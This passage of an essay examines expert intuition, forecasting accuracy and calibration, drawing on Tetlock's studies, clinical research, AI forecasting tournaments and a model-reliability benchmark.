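The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer draws a different lesson from the success of crude formulas. He argues that when nobody knows all the possible outcomes or their probabilities, simple rules of thumb are often the best way to decide, rather than a second-best substitute for calculation. One of his rules, take-the-best, chooses between two options by first checking the most predictive cue. If that cue favors one option, the rule picks that option and ignores the remaining cues. If not, it moves on to the next cue.

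In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression on 20 real prediction problems. Regression was correct 77% of the time on the data used to fit the two methods, and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. A complex method can fit more accidental patterns in the data. When data are scarce, this can reduce accuracy more than leaving out useful cues does.

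Dawes describes a similar result with loan officers. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74% correctly. A rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers beat it. But picking the best ratio after seeing the results gives the rule an unfair advantage, so it would need another test on new firms.

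This evidence supports simple rules, but not necessarily intuition. Gigerenzer also believes that good intuitions often rest on such rules. If people naturally used take-the-best, they should do particularly well when each cue outweighs all the lesser ones combined, because the rule then loses nothing by ignoring the lesser cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people were least accurate and least consistent in those environments. Most of their tasks involved numerical estimates, though, and take-the-best is a rule for choosing between options. Even an expert who relies on a good simple rule might gain from writing it down and following it every time.

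### Clinicians and AI systems

AI systems can use information that clinicians once had to code by hand, such as the appearance of an X-ray. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women screened for breast cancer in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

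The developers had trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. It learned from images linked to confirmed diagnoses, so it did not simply copy radiologists' opinions the way Goldberg's models copied psychologists'. Biopsies confirmed the cancers found in the trial but could not reveal those that screening missed, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings.

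Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this could be due to chance. The rate of these cancers matters because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding more of those would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. The trial shows that radiologists work better with this system than in pairs without it, but it did not test the system alone.

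*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) compared an AI system, built around OpenAI's o3 language model, with experienced general physicians on 304 difficult published cases. The system and the physicians had to ask for each finding and order each test, and the diagnosis printed in the medical journal counted as correct. The system was right about 80% of the time, while the physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians could not consult colleagues, reference books or the internet, and many of these cases would normally go to a specialist. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the gap between the system and ordinary medical practice.

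A larger study in working clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 sites in Nairobi. Some clinicians had help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Its developers had not trained it on patient outcomes from these clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had this help. The reviewers judged errors by their own expert opinion rather than by patient outcomes, and they could have shared blind spots with the clinicians or the model. When the clinics later asked patients how they were, 3.8% of the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

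## Political forecasting and the limits of prediction

Political experts seldom find out how good their predictions are. Many predictions are too vague to check, and the events may be years away. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock, whose study Kahneman and Klein relied on, noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock began collecting forecasts that were precise enough to score, and published the results in 2005.

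### Specialists and outsiders

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes the study's design. Each expert answered about seventeen questions per country, covering two countries inside their field and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, and the expert gave each one a probability. For example, the ruling party could lose, keep or strengthen its majority, and economic growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Short-term questions looked one or two years ahead, and long-term questions usually looked three to five years ahead.

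Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration (how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened) and discrimination (how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that did not). This table gives the scores as percentages.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted |
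|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-term | 15% | 16% |
| Specialists, long-term | 16% | 13% |
| Non-specialists, short-term | 15% | 14% |
| Non-specialists, long-term | 14% | 13% |

Specialists had a small advantage in the short term and none in the long term. Kahneman and Klein describe the comparison group as untrained newspaper readers, but the non-specialists in these figures were experts from other fields. The result therefore suggests that knowing a particular country well added little to a good general knowledge of politics, not that knowledge of politics is useless.

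Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists had trouble beating a simple statistical rule when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The rule ignored the details of each case and based each outcome's probability on how often such outcomes usually happen. The study did not find that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, although popular accounts often say it did.

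### The argument that long-range forecasting is impossible

Kahneman and Klein concluded from the 2005 study that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible", because large-scale historical developments are too complex. To support this, they imagined that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

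This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to foresee particular wars and revolutions decades ahead, but it does not rule out every long-range forecast. Someone in 1900 who had no way to foresee Stalin might still have predicted that people would keep moving from farms to cities.

The 2005 study also contains little evidence about long-term forecasts. Only a few of its 10-year forecasts, and none of its 25-year forecasts, had come due when Tetlock published it. Accuracy was lower on the long-term questions than on the short-term ones, and Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out". But the share of variation that specialists predicted fell only from 16% to 13%, still well above zero.

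### Forecasting with practice and scores

Tetlock's next large project gave forecasters much better conditions for learning. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers could update their probabilities as news came in, and most questions had a definite answer within one to six months, so they soon saw how well they had done.

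The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them brief training in probability. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, writes in *Not So Fast* (2026) that teams consistently outperformed individuals in these trials. The researchers also used scores to identify the most accurate volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, and let them work together.

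Open Philanthropy reports that about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers did roughly as well as chance at telling which events would happen, while superforecasters did substantially better. The superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

Valid cues therefore existed one year ahead, but most volunteers missed them. The random assignment shows that training and teamwork helped people use such cues. How much the superforecasters owed to feedback is less clear, because the project selected them for accuracy and some may have been good from the start. The project also provides little evidence about forecasts beyond a year.

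### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had meanwhile kept some much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

The first group had 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. The second had 34, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. They spent about a minute on each country. The candidates for nuclear weapons included Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Sweden. Three countries on the lists changed their nuclear status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases.

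Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Average Brier score | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
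| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Proliferation specialists clearly beat the generalists, but the border specialists did no better than anyone else. The proliferation specialists also beat a forecasting rule that used the actual frequency of change over the following decades, which nobody could have known in advance.

The specialists' average 25-year forecast was 71% for Pakistan and 72% for North Korea, compared with 51% and 52% among generalists. They were not simply more alarmed, because they gave lower probabilities than the generalists did for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which never built a bomb. They gave Iran 52%, and it had not become a declared nuclear power by 2022. Even if it had, the specialists would still have been more accurate than the generalists.

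*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how likely a forecaster was to give a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The follow-up adopts political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular, but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain technology and money to build a nuclear bomb, and its leaders must think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. Borders can change in many more ways, so someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about Ethiopia.

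These results count against the claim that long-range forecasting is impossible, but they rest on few events. Only three countries acquired weapons, and only one of those events, Pakistan's tests in 1998, came within five years of a forecast about that country. The statistical tests also treat the overlapping 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country as separate cases. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was relatively calm.

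### A tournament about threats to humanity

A more recent test, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats from artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

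Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two very simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, and it did not beat the trend forecast.

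The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters' median estimate for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

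The choice of questions somewhat favored the simple methods, since many concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Still, a trend is a cue that everyone in the tournament could have looked up. When a trend predicts better than people do, they have either ignored it or departed from it for bad reasons, like clinicians who override a sound formula.

### Missing cues or missing feedback

The experts in the 2005 study may have failed because of missing cues, missing feedback or both. If cues are missing, practice will not help, and preparing for several outcomes is better than looking for a wiser expert. If feedback is missing, scoring people's forecasts should help them forecast better.

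In the long-range forecasts, the proliferation specialists beat the generalists but the border specialists did not. A difference in the cues explains this more easily than a lack of feedback, because neither group of specialists could have practiced on many 25-year forecasts. The proliferation specialists probably learned from studying how weapons programs work, which is closer to task information than to outcome feedback. Only nine countries had nuclear weapons by 2023, too few for anyone to learn the pattern by trial and error.

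Even on borders, forecasters had some useful cues. Specialists and generalists both did much better than chance at 25 years, and both beat the rule based on actual frequencies. But there seems to be no further cue that specialists can use and well-informed outsiders cannot.

Results from the Good Judgment Project support the other explanation, at least for events up to a year away. Training and teamwork improved the forecasts, which could not have happened if the cues had been missing. Superforecasters in the tournament on threats to humanity had excellent records on earlier questions, but they did not beat a trend line on questions about technology two or three years ahead, which suggests that such skill does not always carry over.

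The evidence suggests that missing feedback and poor methods explain much of the failure on short-term questions, while a lack of cues matters more as forecasts look further ahead. Cues run out sooner for some subjects than for others, so a single limit of five or ten years for all political forecasts would be misleading.

### AI systems and superforecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices or interest rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or post probabilities for them.

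In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system generates subquestions, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

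Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human scores were two years old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating normally contribute to their success. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

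Good Judgment's other main objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price before that correction.

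The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so the prices did not give the AI systems an unfair advantage. But a good score on the market questions mostly reflects the knowledge of the people who set the price, and the forecaster contributes only the improvement on that price.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system's forecasts could add information to a prediction market's. Their system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than a busy prediction market on 1,610 harder questions from that market. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the system had picked up some information that the price did not fully reflect.

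### Results since August 2026

Newer tournaments avoid the problem of the old human scores. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions in the same season to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, but they could still look for a public market on the same event. A comparison score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the AI team did worse.

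| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest figure. Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. The best individual forecasters are still human, but only four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

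Other competitions show a similar change. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that an AI system was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on August 20. De Neufville is a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

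Equal performance could mean that people and AI systems are both close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance in the events themselves causes most of the remaining error. But AI systems could also still be improving and only temporarily level with people. If they clearly outperform the best human forecasters on the same questions, those forecasters must have been missing valid cues. If their performance levels off instead, the case for a limit becomes stronger.

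### Learning from resolved questions

AI developers can give a model the feedback that most political experts never had. They collect questions whose outcomes are known and show the model each question with only the news that was available before the outcome. The model reasons and states a probability, and a program scores it against what happened. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to make the model more likely to reason in the ways that scored well.

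Suppose a model makes two attempts to predict whether a government will win an election, and the government wins. One attempt estimates an 80% chance of winning and gets a Brier score of 0.04, while the other estimates 30% and gets 0.49. Training moves the model toward the first attempt. That may be a mistake in this case, because the government could have been lucky, but over thousands of questions the luck largely averages out.

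The forecasting company Mantic used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to forecast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, level with Google's more recent Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can also be trained on far more cases than the hundred or so in a typical laboratory experiment. A political analyst might need a whole career to see the 400 cases it takes to notice a weak cue, but 400 cases is little training data for a model. Training also uses an exact record of each forecast, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of what they predicted.

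Mantic's test used questions that had already resolved, so the outcomes may have been in the model's earlier training data or in misdated news articles it found. Instructing a model to ignore what it learned in training does not work well. Live tournaments are therefore a stronger test, and Mantic's systems have also ranked highly in those, though perhaps without this model.

It also matters that forecasts are scored against outcomes rather than other people's opinions. Metaculus once adjusted a model's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of the platform's users. On live questions scored by outcomes, the adjusted version averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71. Metaculus has not established why, but the users' forecasts may have been out of date or the questions unrepresentative.

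Training on outcomes is much harder for long-range forecasts. To practice 25-year forecasts in 2026, a model would need questions from 2001 or earlier and no knowledge of anything that happened after they were asked. Developers mostly have recent questions that resolved quickly, so a model that forecasts the distant future is working outside the conditions it was trained in. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the main open problem to be how accuracy declines on unfamiliar types of question. Short-term accuracy has so far also been little help in deciding which human forecasters to believe about the long term. In the tournament on threats to humanity, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100.

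## Why confidence does not show that an intuition is sound

Kahneman learned from his own experience to distrust confidence. In 1955, while serving in the Israeli army's psychological research unit, he assessed candidates for officer training. After field tests, other observations and an interview, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how that person would do in training and later in combat. Data from the officer training school then showed that the assessments had negligible validity. According to Kahneman and Klein, he remained just as convinced that he understood each case.

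Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, meaning the unjustified confidence that often comes with clinical judgment. The figures may have slightly understated his accuracy. If the school admitted only candidates with good assessments, the correlation would have shrunk, as it did for the hiring manager. Even a somewhat better record would not have justified near certainty about any candidate. His feeling of certainty came from the particular person in front of him rather than from the record of his assessments as a group.

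### Why weak evidence can feel strong

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, rather than on how good it is. Evidence that is both redundant and flimsy therefore tends to make people too confident.

Suppose a field test and an interview each have a correlation of 0.3 with an officer's later performance. If the two are uncorrelated with each other, their combined correlation with performance is 0.42, but they will conflict for half the candidates, with one pointing to an above-average officer and the other to a below-average one. Now suppose the assessor watches the field test first and that impression influences the interview rating, so that the two results have a correlation of 0.9. They will then agree for about 86% of candidates, so the assessor will feel more confident. But the assessor's predictions will be less accurate, because the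 combined correlation with performance falls to 0.31, hardly better than that of either result alone.

Medical studies have found similar effects. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students reported how sure they were of a diagnosis. In one study, extra information about the patient raised confidence even when it had no diagnostic value. In another, a false patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to wrong diagnoses, yet they remained fairly confident. Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, so single results like these are only suggestive.

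If agreement among the evidence inflates confidence, looking for contrary evidence should reduce it. The review describes an experiment in which clinicians who had to consider alternative diagnoses became more accurate and better calibrated. Asking clinicians to reflect, without telling them how, did not seem to help. Kahneman and Klein both favor a similar exercise for project teams, which Klein calls a premortem. Team members imagine their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. People can think of more criticisms when told that failure is certain, and the exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that a committed team would otherwise suppress.

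### Guessing Julie's grades

A single piece of evidence can feel especially convincing because there is no other evidence to contradict it. This helps explain why people expect Julie, the student who read fluently at age four, to have equally impressive grades. They are answering an easier question than the one asked, a shortcut psychologists call attribute substitution.

Suppose grade averages have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and Julie's early reading was two standard deviations above the mean. Predicting that her grades will be equally far above the mean gives 3.0 + 2 × 0.4, or 3.8. If the correlation between early reading and university grades is 0.3, the best guess is only three-tenths as far from the mean, at 3.24.

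The correlation also determines how sure anyone should be about Julie's grades. Among students who read as early as she did, grade averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.38, compared with 0.40 among all students. Someone who learns about her reading should therefore be almost as uncertain about her grades as before. The guess of 3.8 feels right because it fits the one known fact so well, but that fact is a very weak predictor of grades.

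Many people miss intuitive errors that are easy to catch. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of the students at universities such as MIT got this wrong, and about 90% at some less selective ones. People who skip a check that takes a few seconds are unlikely to look up the correlation between early reading and grades.

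### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be calibrated, giving probabilities that match how often events happen, without being able to discriminate between the events that happen and those that don't. The reverse is also possible. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and Ana and Ben make these forecasts:

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 100 | 30 |
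| Ben | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 40% | 70 | 0 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she gives every day the same chance of rain, so her forecasts don't separate wet days from dry ones. Ben's forecasts separate them perfectly but are badly calibrated, since it always rains when he gives a 60% chance and never when he gives 40%. Ben has the better Brier score, 0.16 against Ana's 0.21. Anyone with a record of his forecasts could also correct them by reading 60% as 100% and 40% as 0%. Ana's forecasts can't be improved this way because they are all the same.

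A person's confidence in their own answers can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong ones. A doctor is calibrated if 80% of the diagnoses they make with 80% confidence are right. Their confidence discriminates if it is higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. A patient deciding whether to get a second opinion needs a doctor whose confidence discriminates. A doctor who is 80% sure of every diagnosis and right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help the patient decide.

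### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) used routine and experimental forecasts from the United States and concluded that forecasters can give reliable, meaning calibrated, probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* also found rain forecasts fairly well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination, which makes the forecasters a little like Ana, though much more useful.

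Forecasters do not always publish exactly what they believe. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, report a 1972 survey answered by 689 US National Weather Service forecasters. About half were influenced by how they thought the public would interpret their numbers. Some moved their forecasts toward a plain yes or no, and others toward the long-term average for the place and season.

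*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) examined judgments that physicians made while treating patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians' main problem was that they overestimated the probability of pneumonia. But they were sensitive to which symptoms predicted it better than others, and they seemed to take proper account of how common it was.

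The error seems to be widespread. In a more recent survey, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the probability of disease in several written scenarios. They typically put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, but the evidence supported 46% to 65%. For breast cancer after a positive mammogram, they typically said 50%, but the evidence supported 3% to 9%.

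Weather forecasters and physicians get very different feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and would have found out after giving a 10% chance too. The forecast is a number, so anyone can later count how often it rained after forecasts of 70%. Physicians in a clinic relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that these physicians preferred the signs that went with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed. Those signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs found across all the pneumonia cases. As in the cases of selective labels, the physicians' choice of whom to X-ray kept them from seeing the cases that could have shown their mistake.

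Feedback may not be the whole explanation. Missing a case of pneumonia can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians may be inclined to give high estimates, while the survey suggests that forecasters feel pressure toward both high and low ones. Forecasters also had guidance from computer models. A comparison within one profession avoids some of these problems. Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) asked 56 pediatricians at different stages of training to estimate the chance of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Pediatricians with more training were better calibrated about the X-rays and better at telling positive from negative ones. For throat cultures, neither skill improved consistently with training. This might be because cultures take longer to come back than X-rays, but a sore throat may also offer fewer valid cues.

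### Easy and hard cases

An experiment published in 2013 tested whether physicians' confidence falls when they are more likely to be wrong. Researchers asked 118 US general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received the history first, then the physical examination, then test results, and reported their diagnoses and confidence at each stage.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence, from 0 to 10 |
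|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| More difficult | 5.8% | 6.4 |

The physicians' accuracy fell by almost nine-tenths, but their confidence fell by only one-ninth. A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean that a physician expects to be right 64% of the time, so the exact amount of overconfidence is uncertain. The small drop in confidence is harder to dismiss. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover their mistakes.

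These physicians got new findings as each case went on, but the experiment did not train them by scoring their confidence, so they relied on what ordinary practice had taught them. Aiyer and colleagues note that clinicians who hear nothing more about a patient may carry on as if they had been right. With only four cases, two of them chosen to be hard, the experiment cannot show how overconfident physicians are in everyday work. But the review supports its general conclusion, since calibration was poor in most of the 33 studies that analyzed it. Some of these studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence. More experience did not always improve calibration, but feedback during training did in two studies.

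### Noticing that something is wrong

Klein's officers and nurses often knew when they were out of their depth, but this does not show that they could tell whether a particular intuition was sound. Klein stresses that real experts notice when a situation is abnormal. Kahneman stresses that people cannot tell where their own intuitions come from, and so cannot separate the skilled ones from the rest. Kahneman and Klein present both claims in their joint article, and the claims are compatible because they concern different abilities. An expert notices an anomaly by comparing the situation with a pattern learned from earlier ones. To tell whether an intuition is sound, the expert would have to recognize what produced it, and people get little practice at that.

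The officer who ordered his crew out of the hot, quiet house illustrates both claims. He noticed that the fire was not behaving as it should, and he credited a sixth sense because he didn't know what had alarmed him. Experiments on anchoring show how little people know about what influences their judgments. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, while those asked about $30,000 are more likely to think of Volkswagens. According to Kahneman and Klein, the two groups' estimates of the average price can differ by as much as $35,000, yet people confidently deny that the first question affected them.

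Noticing anomalies is itself an intuitive skill, so it needs valid cues and practice. People who have the skill still miss errors in situations that look normal. Suppose a physician is wrong about 20 of 100 patients and senses something odd in 12 of the 100, including 8 of the 20. When the physician feels uneasy, the chance of a mistake is 67%, high enough to justify acting on the feeling. When nothing seems odd, the chance is still 14%, not much below the overall rate of 20%, so the physician should not take comfort from the absence of unease.

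The medical evidence fits this picture fairly well. Aiyer and colleagues found that experienced clinicians seem better at recognizing complex cases and adjusting their confidence. In one study, their first diagnoses were no more accurate than others', but they were more willing to change them and ask for more information. Even the internists in the 2013 experiment, whose confidence scores barely reflected how hard the cases were, asked for more reference materials on harder cases, so they may have sensed the difficulty.

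An expert's doubt is informative, but someone without expertise doesn't know what a normal case looks like and may feel no doubt at all. An outsider therefore can't learn much from a person's doubt, or lack of it, without already knowing whether that person is an expert. This is why Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning in it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

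An AI developer can train a model's confidence directly, which few professions do for their members. A language model can state a probability that its answer is right, and in many subjects a program can check the answer. If the training rewards only correct answers, the stated probability has no effect on the reward, so always stating 100% earns as much as reporting uncertainty.

The developer can change this by subtracting the Brier score from the reward. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the average penalty is:

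p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best when its stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. If an answer is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 100% loses 0.40 points on average, while 60% loses 0.24. If a right answer also earns 1 point, the model has no reason to choose an answer that is sure to be wrong. When q equals p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

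Mantic's training on resolved forecasting questions worked on a similar principle. But a forecasting score combines calibration and discrimination, so the model's higher score does not show how much its calibration improved.

It is also uncertain how far trained calibration extends beyond the questions used in training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give calibrated probabilities and then tested them on other tasks. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Similarly, a model that has learned that it gets 90% of a certain type of question right may state 90% for a question that only resembles that type, and nothing in its training would have penalized the mistake. Calibration measured on familiar questions therefore may not hold in other settings, and someone who plans to use the model elsewhere needs to test it there.

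### Confidence and reliability

A model can be well calibrated and still not be reliable enough for its task. Suppose two models each process 1,000 invoices and get 970 right. The first assigns 97% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 50% confidence to 50 answers, 25 of which are wrong, and 99.5% to the other 950, 5 of which are wrong. Both models are calibrated, but a clerk would have to check all 1,000 of the first model's answers to find its 30 errors, and could find 25 of the second model's 30 by checking only 50.

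*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability without asking models how confident they were. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model that answered each variant in a group four times would get all 16 answers right.

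| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 answers in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models averaged 97% on one try and 86% when they had to be right every time. Much of this drop comes from requiring several right answers instead of one. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of groups would be free of errors. The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. People might not do better than the models. Those who tried the original questions got 91% right, and nobody tested them repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates do not apply to easy questions in general.

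Asking a model the same question several times and trusting the answer that keeps coming back catches only some of its errors. Across the models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The rest came from questions it got wrong all six times, where its answers could agree and still be wrong. Asking several different models has a similar weakness. In one group, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, although they made few mistakes on the other three. Their agreement would be reassuring but largely redundant, like that of the field test and the interview.

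The models' expressions of doubt have not been shown to be a reliable guide either. When Anthropic's models were wrong, they hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so the higher rate could mean that Anthropic's models were better at detecting their mistakes or that they hedge more often in general.

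Some errors closely resemble attribute substitution, in that the model answered a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. In 8% of the wrong answers, it solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had been changed, or accepted a false premise, and missed the anomaly that should have signaled a problem.

Extra reasoning helped much more with some kinds of question than with others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. A model can rework a calculation and find the mistake, as a student can with the bat-and-ball problem. If it has misread a picture, further reasoning may only build on the error.

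## Copying a slow process into a fast model

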